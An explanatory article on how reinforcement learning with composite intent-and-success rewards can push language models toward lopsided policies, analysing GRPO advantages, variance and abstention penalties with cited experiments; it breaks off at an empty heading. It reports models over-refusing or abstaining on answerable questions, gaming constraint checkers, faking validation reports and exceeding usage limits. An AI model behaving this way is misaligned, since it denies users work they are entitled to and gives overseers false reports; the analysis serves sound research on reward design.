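# When a model trained on intent and success rewards collects only the easier one

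## What is an intent-and-success reward, and what makes one of its terms cheap?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that combines two or more separately measured terms is called a composite reward. Developers often use two terms. One measures whether the model completed the task, for example by giving a correct answer or writing code that passes its tests. The other measures whether the model respected what the user wanted, for example by keeping to stated constraints and permissions, admitting what it did not know, or asking when the request was unclear.

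A model can raise a composite reward by improving on both parts, or by collecting the easier part and neglecting the other. In the second case, training may produce an assistant that turns down hard requests, asks question after question, or returns an empty answer that fits the required format. It may also produce the opposite failure, an assistant that finishes the job by doing things the user had ruled out.

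### How the training works

Training of this kind starts from a model that can already write fluent answers, called the base policy. A "policy" here is the model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Training changes how often the model gives each kind of response. For example, the base policy might respond to a certain request with a full attempt seven times out of ten, a question twice and a refusal once.

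In each round of training, the program picks a prompt and has the current model respond to it several times. Each complete response is called a rollout. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, a rollout covers every command and result up to the final answer. A checking program, or a second model acting as judge, scores each rollout. The algorithm converts these scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than the others in its comparison group. It then adjusts the model to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with larger adjustments for larger advantages. The next round samples from the adjusted model.

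*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the main methods from one quantity, the expected reward. This is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's score times the probability that the current policy produces it. The developer fixes the scoring rule, so training can raise the sum only by moving probability from low-scoring rollouts to higher-scoring ones, regardless of why they scored well.

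Many of the experiments on composite rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, Rᵢ is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose four rollouts score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update pushes the probability of the best rollout up and that of the worst down, and the two in the middle contribute nothing. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The original runs used 64 rollouts per question, while groups of four to sixteen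 are common in later work.

Most descriptions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which penalises the model during training for moving its output probabilities away from those of the base policy. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It discourages drastic changes in behaviour, even those that would increase the reward. Developers choose its strength. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, while Tu and Tu (2026) trained without a KL term in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*.

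### The two terms

The success term of the reward scores whether the model accomplished the task, and the intent term scores whether it respected what the user wanted. Real rewards rarely use these labels, but the two parts are usually easy to identify.

Tu and Tu focused on permissions. Their agent works in a command line and with external services, and it can often complete a task while reading files or changing records that the task never required. The success term has a weight of 0.60 and comes from fixed checks such as hidden tests and exact answers. For the intent term, the researchers define how much authority is sufficient for each task along six dimensions, including writing data, reading secrets and reaching outside the environment. The reward subtracts points for authority beyond that level and for attempts that the environment had to block, and it adds 0.10 when the agent correctly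 hands the matter to a human.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored how an agent deals with a simulated user who gives vague instructions. The success term is the correctness of the result, such as whether the agent found the right functions in a codebase. Under the intent terms, the agent earns 0.05 if the user can answer all its questions without effort, loses 0.1 for each question the user cannot usefully answer, and loses 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user. It earns another 0.05 for following the user's stated preference about how to interact.

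A reward can account for honest uncertainty with a single three-valued score. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The point for correctness acts as the success term, and the deduction for a false answer as the intent term. Suppose a group has two rollouts, one that declines to answer and one that invents an answer. Under a plain right-or-wrong score, both get −1 and their advantages are zero, so training doesn't favor admitting ignorance. Under the three-valued score, they get 0 and −1, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1 and −1.

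Composite rewards like this can work. Tu and Tu report that the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task within its authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48% in the best of three training runs. The other two runs reached about 86% on a smaller check, still well above the starting model.

A small invented example shows how the same arithmetic can go wrong. Suppose a user makes a hard request and the model has three options. In each rollout, each term is 0 or 1, and the two terms are independent within an option. The table gives the averages.

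| Option | Intent (I) | Success (S) | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attempt | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Declining or asking again | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Finishing while ignoring the user's wishes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Declining earns the highest average reward of the three, 1.0, because it breaks no constraint and oversteps no permission, and so collects the whole intent term every time. A careful attempt is the most likely to give the user everything. It scores 2 in 12% of rollouts, compared with 5% for finishing regardless and 0% for declining. But it often fails at the task and sometimes breaks a constraint or oversteps a permission. It scores 0 in 32% of rollouts, which brings its average below 1.0.

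The ranking depends on the request. A careful attempt would rank first if it succeeded more than four times in ten. If ignoring the user's wishes completed the task more than nine times in ten, that option would beat declining, and the model would collect the success reward instead of the intent reward.

Adding the terms also discards information. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that under equal weights, a rollout with scores (1, 0) gets the same total reward as one with (0, 1). In the group that scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, the two rollouts that scored 1 could be a polite refusal and a job finished against the user's instructions. GRPO gives both an advantage of zero.

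### What makes a term cheap

The cheap term is the one the current model can raise with the smallest change in behaviour. In the toy example, this is the intent term, because almost any model can already write a refusal, while succeeding at a hard task may take skills the model lacks.

A term's cheapness is separate from its weight, the number the developer multiplies it by, and from its importance, how much the user cares about it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The length limit is a stated constraint, so it serves here as a simple intent term. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a nearly full length score within about 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. The two terms had equal weights, but correctness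 was more important because a wrong answer is of little use at any length. When the researchers cut the length term's weight to three quarters and then to half for a larger model, the share of overlong answers barely changed. They conclude that a model often prioritizes a much easier objective "regardless of the assigned weights".

A reward term can sound easy and still be learned late. Formatting sounds easier than getting the content right, but when He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools in *SAW*, the correctness score levelled off first, around step 25 to 30. The format score stayed near zero until then and climbed only afterwards. The scales may partly explain this, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so nominally equal weights gave correctness more influence.

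How easy a term is to earn probably also depends on the starting model. On a standard test of tool calling, Liu and colleagues measured the correct format in 4.74% of outputs from an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in 58.37% of outputs from the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. The larger model only has to produce the format more often, while the smaller one rarely produces an example for training to reinforce.

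In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the reward can only rise slowly when reward variance is low. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are among the responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Even a scorer that ranks every pair of responses correctly can give almost no signal if the likely responses all get nearly the same score, and a scorer that works well for one model can give nearly equal scores to another model's likely responses. For a term that is 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that earn it, so the variance is 0.25 if half the rollouts earn the term and about 0.01 if one in a hundred does. The theorem concerns the reward as a whole and sets a minimum time for it to rise, so it does not by itself predict which of two terms will rise first. It does support defining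 a term as cheap only relative to a particular policy.

*DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after reinforcement learning by sampling many answers to each problem. Training made the correct answer the majority answer more often, but it did not increase the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer was correct. In that experiment, training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Refusals, hedges and clarifying questions are usually among the things a model can already produce.

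How cheap a term is also changes during training. Once nearly every rollout earns a term in full, the term is saturated and no longer distinguishes between rollouts. Wang and colleagues measure saturation by where a batch's average score lies between the term's lowest and highest possible values. The distance from that average to the highest value is the term's headroom. A term with a lot of headroom need not be cheap, and they caution that training may not be able to gain all of it. In the toy example, success has plenty of headroom under all three options, but no option earns it more than half the time.

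### What counts as a lopsided policy

A lopsided policy is a trained model that scores high on one reward term by giving up the other. It can resemble several other things, and a single response is often not enough to tell them apart.

Some refusals are justified. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed a question as beyond the model's knowledge if none of them was correct. Saying "I don't know" to such a question gives up no realistic chance of success. They call it overly conservative to abstain on a question the model could answer. Some clarifying questions are justified too. Sun and colleagues deliberately made their prompts vague, so that an agent could get the missing details only from the simulated user. An agent that submits a wrong solution without asking anything gets the worst rating for user effort, because the user then has to find and fix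 the mistake.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) includes a task only after running a reference solution that meets the goal within the rules. When such a solution exists and the model is capable of finding it, a policy of declining gives up successes the model could have achieved. The toy request is less clear-cut because a careful attempt succeeds only one time in five, and whether the user would want that attempt depends on the consequences of failure. A model may be right to refuse one such request, but it refuses too often if it has learned to refuse all of them, along with easier ones it could have handled.

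An acceptable trade-off can also look like neglect of one term. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model cut the share of overlong answers on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 85.6% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Someone paying for every token might gladly accept that, and since the model still solves half the problems, it would be odd to call the result neglect of correctness. No formula determines when a trade-off becomes lopsided, so the developer has to decide how much of one term they would exchange for the other, preferably before seeing the results.

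Exploiting a faulty checker is a separate problem, at least in principle. A checker is faulty when its score can rise without an improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Shen trained a small model on tasks with accurate and faulty checkers, using only the task reward, which is equivalent to giving the intent term zero weight. In one task, the agent completed jobs using an external service, with a limit on how much it could use. The reward accurately measured real output. Training increased that output but also sharply increased profitable violations of the limit, so the model did more work by taking resources without permission. In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish a validation report, and the reward was based on the report. The reported score approached its maximum while the actual repair work declined. Measuring the repairs better would address the second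 case but not the first, where the measurement was already accurate.

The two problems can occur together. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the request (the task itself) from the constraints (conditions on the response). Common tests of instruction following check only the constraints. When one prompt required exactly five numbers in the response, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and received full credit. Judges rated that response 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint.

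When the researchers used this kind of check as a training reward for five small model configurations, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 on a 100-point scale, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The checker accurately measures whether the response met the constraint, but not whether the model followed the instruction. The problem can therefore be described as a faulty checker or as a reward that lacks a success term. Either way, the policy has learned to satisfy the constraint and neglect the request.

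## Why does training favour the cheaper term?

Training can produce a lopsided policy for two reasons. Sometimes that policy earns the highest possible score, so the problem lies in the reward, not the training. In other cases, a balanced policy would score higher, but the model never learns it.

In the toy example, declining scored 1.0 and a careful attempt scored 0.8. If the model can never raise its success rate above the original 20%, declining is the better policy under that reward, and longer training will only make the model decline more reliably. If practice could raise the success rate to 70%, a careful attempt would total 1.3, well above declining. But the model starts at 20%, where declining receives more reward, so training first makes attempts rarer. The model then gets less practice, and if it stops attempting altogether, its success rate never improves.

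If declining earns the most, the developer has to change the reward. If a better policy exists but training misses it, different practice problems or a stronger starting model may be enough. A developer who already has a balanced model can score it and the lopsided model with the same reward. If the balanced model scores higher, training missed a better policy.

### When neglecting a term pays best

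Economists studied this problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could measure some of a worker's output and pay for it. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. The formal argument goes as follows:

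1. A worker divides effort between two tasks. The personal cost depends only on the total, so an extra hour costs the same on either task.
2. The worker moves effort towards whichever task pays more for the next hour. Both tasks get effort only if that extra pay is equal.
3. The employer can't measure one of the tasks, so an extra hour on it never earns extra pay.
4. Any bonus for the measured task therefore draws all the effort there.
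5. Most people will do some work without a bonus. On a fixed wage they lose nothing by dividing that work as the employer asks, so if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better than any bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a contractor renovating a house, where the owner can measure whether the work finished on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it.

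A composite reward differs from this case because it measures both terms. A model may still abandon one of them if it takes much more effort to produce. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applied the economic model to AI training and allowed qualities to differ in the effort they require, with formatting as an easy example and factual accuracy as a hard one. In this theory, the AI model has a limited amount of effort to divide between them. It puts none into accuracy if the first unit of effort there would add less to the weighted score than the last unit put into formatting. For example, if that last unit still adds 1 point and the first unit on accuracy would add only half a point, accuracy gets no effort, even if it is measured perfectly.

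Wang and Huang's main theorem is about qualities that the evaluation leaves out, so it bears less directly on composite rewards. It is also unclear what effort means for a language model. Wang and Huang take it to be computation, which is always finite. That seems reasonable for a model dividing a limited response between reasoning and presentation, but less so for a model deciding whether to refuse.

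Research on side effects led to a more specific prediction. The aim was an agent that completes its task without unnecessary damage, and the usual method was to subtract a penalty for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's goal as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If μ is very large, they wrote, "the AI will do nothing". They considered lowering μ step by step until the agent did something useful, but warned that a single step might take it from inaction straight to dangerous behaviour. In some cases there might be no safe setting at all.

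The toy example, with its original success rate of 20%, also has no weighting that makes a careful attempt the best policy. Suppose the developer keeps the weight on intent at 1 and gradually raises the weight on success. Declining always earns 1.0. At a success weight of 1.8, finishing while ignoring the user's wishes also earns 1.0, and a careful attempt earns only 0.96. Above 1.8, ignoring the user's wishes earns the most, so the best policy switches directly from declining to ignoring the user. If careful attempts succeeded 30% of the time, they would rank first at any success weight between about 1.3 and 2.5, so whether a good weight exists can depend on how capable the model is.

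Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, were more hopeful about finding a middle setting. They described an agent that should walk around a vase but break eggs to make an omelette. The penalty has to outweigh the few steps saved by walking through the vase, but not the value of the omelette. In small grid worlds, several of their penalties produced the desired behaviour. However, for each penalty and each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, a score the agent never saw. Their results show that a suitable weight existed in those worlds, but a developer without the true score might not find it.

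*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an experiment in which we can calculate exactly when the agent stops doing its task. The agent received 1 point for reaching a goal, minus a penalty for actions that changed its ability to pursue a set of other, randomly chosen rewards, compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore incurred no penalty. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced that ability to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. With a penalty weight of λ, the net reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ. This was 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67 but negative for any weight above 1, and at those weights the agent never finished by reaching the goal. Better learning would not have helped, because finishing gave less reward than doing nothing.

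*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) later found a similar tension in a richer environment, where training with an impact penalty almost always reduced performance on the task. Where new patterns appeared on their own, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy them rather than stay passive, because destroying them brought the world closer to its starting state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one the system adjusts as it runs, to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

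A refusal is the closest a language model comes to doing nothing, and it is just as safe a choice unless the reward penalises needless refusals.

### When learning misses the better policy

A balanced policy may have the highest score and still be out of reach, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If no rollout in a group earns the success term, or if every rollout does, the term has no effect on the advantages. For a term that each rollout earns with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes is

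1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Share of rollouts that earn the term | Groups of 8 in which it varies | Groups of 64 in which it varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Suppose the model earns the success term 1% of the time and the intent term half the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, success affects the advantages in about 8% of groups, while intent affects them in 99%. So in most updates the model learns only about intent. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes a related problem in training on reasoning questions, where progress on the hard ones is "bottlenecked by the rarity of correct rollouts".

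Some training methods discard uninformative groups of rollouts. DAPO, as described in *GD²PO* (2026), keeps only prompts whose rollouts had different outcomes. With a composite reward, this would help only if the filter checked success separately. If no rollout in a group succeeds but only some earn the intent term, their total scores still differ, so a filter on the total would keep the group.

Even when a rollout succeeds, the easier term can weaken the effect of that success. Suppose one rollout in eight succeeds. If success were the only term, that rollout would have a large advantage, about 2.65. Now suppose there is also an intent term, which four other rollouts earn by declining and the successful one fails to earn. Five rollouts score 1 and three score 0, so the successful rollout's advantage drops to 0.77, the same as that of each refusal.

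Once the model that could succeed 70% of the time has almost stopped trying, training rarely gives it a signal to try more. If it attempts the task in one rollout out of a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts contain an attempt. Even then, 58% of attempts score no higher than a refusal, because they fail at the task, break a constraint or both. If the model declines every time, it gets no signal to try.

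In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a task it never solved at the start, which was to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. They tried a standard variant of GRPO and three methods meant to help when rewards are scarce, for example by giving credit for intermediate steps or encouraging varied answers. All four ended with a success rate of zero, but all four could learn a much smaller version of the task, which the base model already solved about 20% of the time.

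Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The model learned to solve the hard graphs with no change to the algorithm or the reward, so it had been capable of learning a high-scoring policy. Other easy graphs didn't work. When they had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the hard graphs before answering. When they had very short branches, it learned a simple lookup. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had learned only the easier half of the training set. This is much the same result as a model collecting only the easier of two reward terms, although the two halves here were kinds of problem.

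Larger groups of rollouts would make rare successes easier to find, but they may not solve the whole problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that learning can stall even when the algorithm uses every possible response instead of a sample. In the basic case, training raises a response's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common response with a modest advantage can therefore rise faster than that of a rare response with a larger advantage.

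In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response earns 1, a mediocre response earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. Suppose the mediocre response starts with a probability of 10% and the best one with 0.1%. The average reward is about −0.82, so their advantages are 1.62 and 1.82. Each response's logit rises in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the mediocre response's logit rises about 90 times as fast. As the mediocre response becomes more common, the best one becomes even rarer, and once the model gives nearly the same response every time, the updates become tiny. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay in reaching the best response can be arbitrarily long if that response is rare enough at the start. When they lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

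This calculation assumes that training on one response does not directly affect the logits of others. Shang and colleagues also show that if the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning the mediocre one need not hinder learning the best one. If their features are opposed, the model may never reach the best response. A partial attempt probably has more in common with a full solution than a refusal does, so a model stuck on refusals is likely to have more trouble reaching a full solution than one stuck on partial attempts.

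The same pattern appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and the model received half a point for each one it met. When it initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could let the same model learn both, so the better policy was attainable. But the starting rates alone didn't determine the outcome, because in some other cases with a large initial gap, the model quickly learned both constraints from the half-point reward.

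### How variance decides which term drives the update

A term may vary in every group and still have little influence, because its differences are small compared with those of the other term. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a formula for the correlation between a reward term and the GRPO advantage:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of term i, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to σᵢ/σ. For example, if two uncorrelated terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.10. Their correlations with the total are then about 0.20 and 0.98, so the update follows the second term almost completely. The correlations are about the same for an uncorrelated pair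 in which a success term is earned 1% of the time and an intent term half the time, because their standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.50.

The imbalance gets worse if the two terms are negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.3, the smaller term's correlation with the advantage falls to about −0.10. Rollouts with high advantages then tend to score worse on the smaller term, so training lowers it. The theorem assumes a very large group, but in a group of eight these correlations will vary by chance.

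Ichihara and colleagues tested the idea on translation. They asked three models with about 3 billion parameters each (Sarashina, Qwen and Llama) to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The BLEURT reward measured accuracy, which is the success term here, and the jReadability reward measured how easy the Japanese was to read, as the user had requested. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. On Llama's translations of news text, for example, the standard deviation was 0.205 for readability and 0.064 for accuracy.

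Ordinary GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simplified English version of the source sentence. That output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

The researchers' alternative, MO-GRPO, divides each term by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. Given the same sentence, Llama trained with MO-GRPO wrote actual Japanese, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy, although it garbled the phrase about working from home. The table gives results on the full test set. Its last column shows how often another model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the output to the base model's, with 50% meaning no preference.

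| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
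| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Normalizing the terms prevented the loss of accuracy in every model but made the gains in readability much smaller. The judge preferred Sarashina's GRPO output to the base model's despite its lower accuracy, so giving up some accuracy for readability may have been worthwhile. Qwen's two scores hardly changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred the new output 88.8% of the time, which suggests that the scores don't measure much of what the judge valued.

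Besides the unequal variance, the readability checkers were faulty because they gave high scores to text in the wrong language. In a similar experiment with Chinese, GRPO increased the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO reduced it to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for using the wrong language cut GRPO's share to 1.2% and raised the judge's preference for its output from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Unequal variance probably explains why readability dominated the training, but the faulty checkers seem to explain most of the damage.

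Generating more rollouts per prompt didn't help. When the researchers increased the group size for Sarashina from two to six, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87, but its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. More sampling helps when successes are rare, but here both scores could already vary in small steps, so the larger groups probably led GRPO to optimise the dominant term more closely. Larger models showed less of a trade-off. With GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained readability without losing accuracy, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.02.

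High-variance terms are often easy to earn, but not always. A term worth 0 or 1 varies most when half the rollouts earn it, which also gives the model plenty of good examples to learn from. But multiplying any term by five makes its standard deviation five times as large without making it easier to earn. Random noise also adds variance. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues had a small network choose among 50 options using three rewards based on the same underlying value, with noise levels of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward dominated GRPO's updates, although a single reading of it is a poor guide to which option is best. GRPO learned the other two slowly or not at all.

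An easy term can also have low variance, as the length reward in Liu and colleagues' experiment did once nearly every rollout earned it. But its influence fades gradually. Wang and colleagues point out that a nearly saturated term can still have a substantial effect as long as it varies within some groups. If 95% of rollouts earn the intent term, it still varies in about a third of groups of eight. That is roughly four times as often as a success term earned 1% of the time, even though success has far more room to improve.

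## When does a penalty for wrong answers teach a model to stop answering?

A model that answers factual questions can avoid every mistake by saying "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers makes this the safe choice, much as an impact penalty makes it safe for an agent to do nothing. The standard rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses λ. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, sets λ to 1.

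### When answering pays

Suppose the model's answer to a question would be correct with probability q. The expected score for answering is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so it should answer. With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. The same 70% chance now gives 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the model should abstain, while a 90% chance gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

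With no penalty, as in right-or-wrong grading, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess loses no points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends penalizing errors. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the proposal as deducting points for errors, giving zero or partial credit for abstaining, and stating the stakes.

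The threshold describes the best policy under the rule, but Che and colleagues prove that training can instead produce a model that abstains on almost everything, including questions it would nearly always get right.

### How training can overshoot the threshold

The proof, published in August 2026, uses a simplified model that first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability p, which it computes from a logit v. Training changes v as follows:

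1. The expected reward on a question is p × m, where m is the expected score for answering, (1 + λ)q − λ.
2. A small change in v changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The reward therefore pushes v with a force of p(1 − p)m.
3. The KL penalty pulls v back towards its value in the base policy, v₀. Its force is p(1 − p)β(v₀ − v), where β is the strength of the penalty.
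4. Together, the two forces are p(1 − p)[m − β(v − v₀)].

If answering loses points, m is negative and v falls. As the model moves away from the base policy, the term in brackets grows, but the factor outside the brackets shrinks much faster. When the model has almost stopped answering, the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty are therefore both close to zero, although developers expect the penalty to pull back harder as the model moves further away. In one example with β = 0.01, the two balance only when the probability of answering is about 10⁻¹³.

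A bonus for varied output fades in the same way. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would not fade, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but standard training doesn't use that version.

So far this explains why the model stops answering hard questions, which is what the rule intends. For the silence to spread to easy questions, three conditions must hold:

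- Answering every question must lose points on average, which means that the average q is below the threshold.
- The questions must share a bounded readout. The model decides whether to answer each of them using the same few parameters and a confidence signal with a limited range, so pushing down the hard questions also pushes down the easy ones.
- Abstaining must be an action that the model can choose during training.

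Without the second condition, each question could have its own logit, which would settle at v₀ + m/β. With a weak KL penalty, the model would then answer almost exactly the questions it should.

Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold for answering is about 0.82. Hard questions make up 80% of the total, and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right. It has a 95% chance on each of the remaining, easy questions. Answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.73. A model that answers only the easy questions averages about 0.15 points per question. But if parameter updates initially shift the model's tendency to answer on all questions together, training favors answering nothing, which scores 0, over answering everything, which averages −2.36.

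The developer would see the average reward rise towards zero and might think training was going well. Che and colleagues prove that, for a long stretch of training, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The collapse need not be permanent, because the model can slowly learn to tell easy questions from hard ones and start answering again. But it learns from so few answers that this may take longer than any realistic training run.

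GRPO adds another distortion when answers become rare, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight gives a wrong answer and the other seven abstain. With λ = 4.5, the mean score is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With λ = 1, the mean and standard deviation shrink in proportion, so the advantage is the same. A lone correct answer has an advantage of +2.65. Every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 0.5.

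This makes the model abstain too often on some questions and answer too often on others. With λ = 4.5, the model should abstain on a question it would get right 70% of the time, but once it rarely answers that question, GRPO pushes the probability of answering up. When answers become more common, the designed penalty takes effect again and pushes the probability down. If each question has its own logit, the probability of answering such a question settles at roughly one over the group size. Questions with less than a 50% chance of success still push the model towards abstaining, and if the readout is shared, this can make it abstain on easy questions too.

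Discarding groups in which every rollout abstained, as DAPO does, doesn't solve the problem. Those groups already have zero advantages, and Che and colleagues prove that discarding them leaves the expected push from the reward per rollout unchanged. It only increases the number of rollouts collected before each update.

### The collapse in a real model

The proof covers the simplified model and some extensions in which answers and refusals use separate parameters. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for both, so Che and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions with a threshold of 0.82. About 80% of the questions were hard for the model, and it answered the other 20% correctly at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be either "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of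 answering. They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so normalization can't explain the results.

On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had lost very little of its ability, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time whenever the researchers forced it to answer.

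In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the hard questions must have caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero on a fixed batch of questions, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

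A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model showed the late escape that the theory allows. Before training, when given the option to abstain, the model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median recovered to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered. In the matching control, the median rose to 0.93 in the first ten steps and then to 1.0.

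These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works in real models. They are weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because the researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. But that condition may be common for difficult factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that uses λ = 1, covered more than 36 leading models at its launch in 2025. Only three scored above zero, according to Che and colleagues.

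### Results with a penalty of 1

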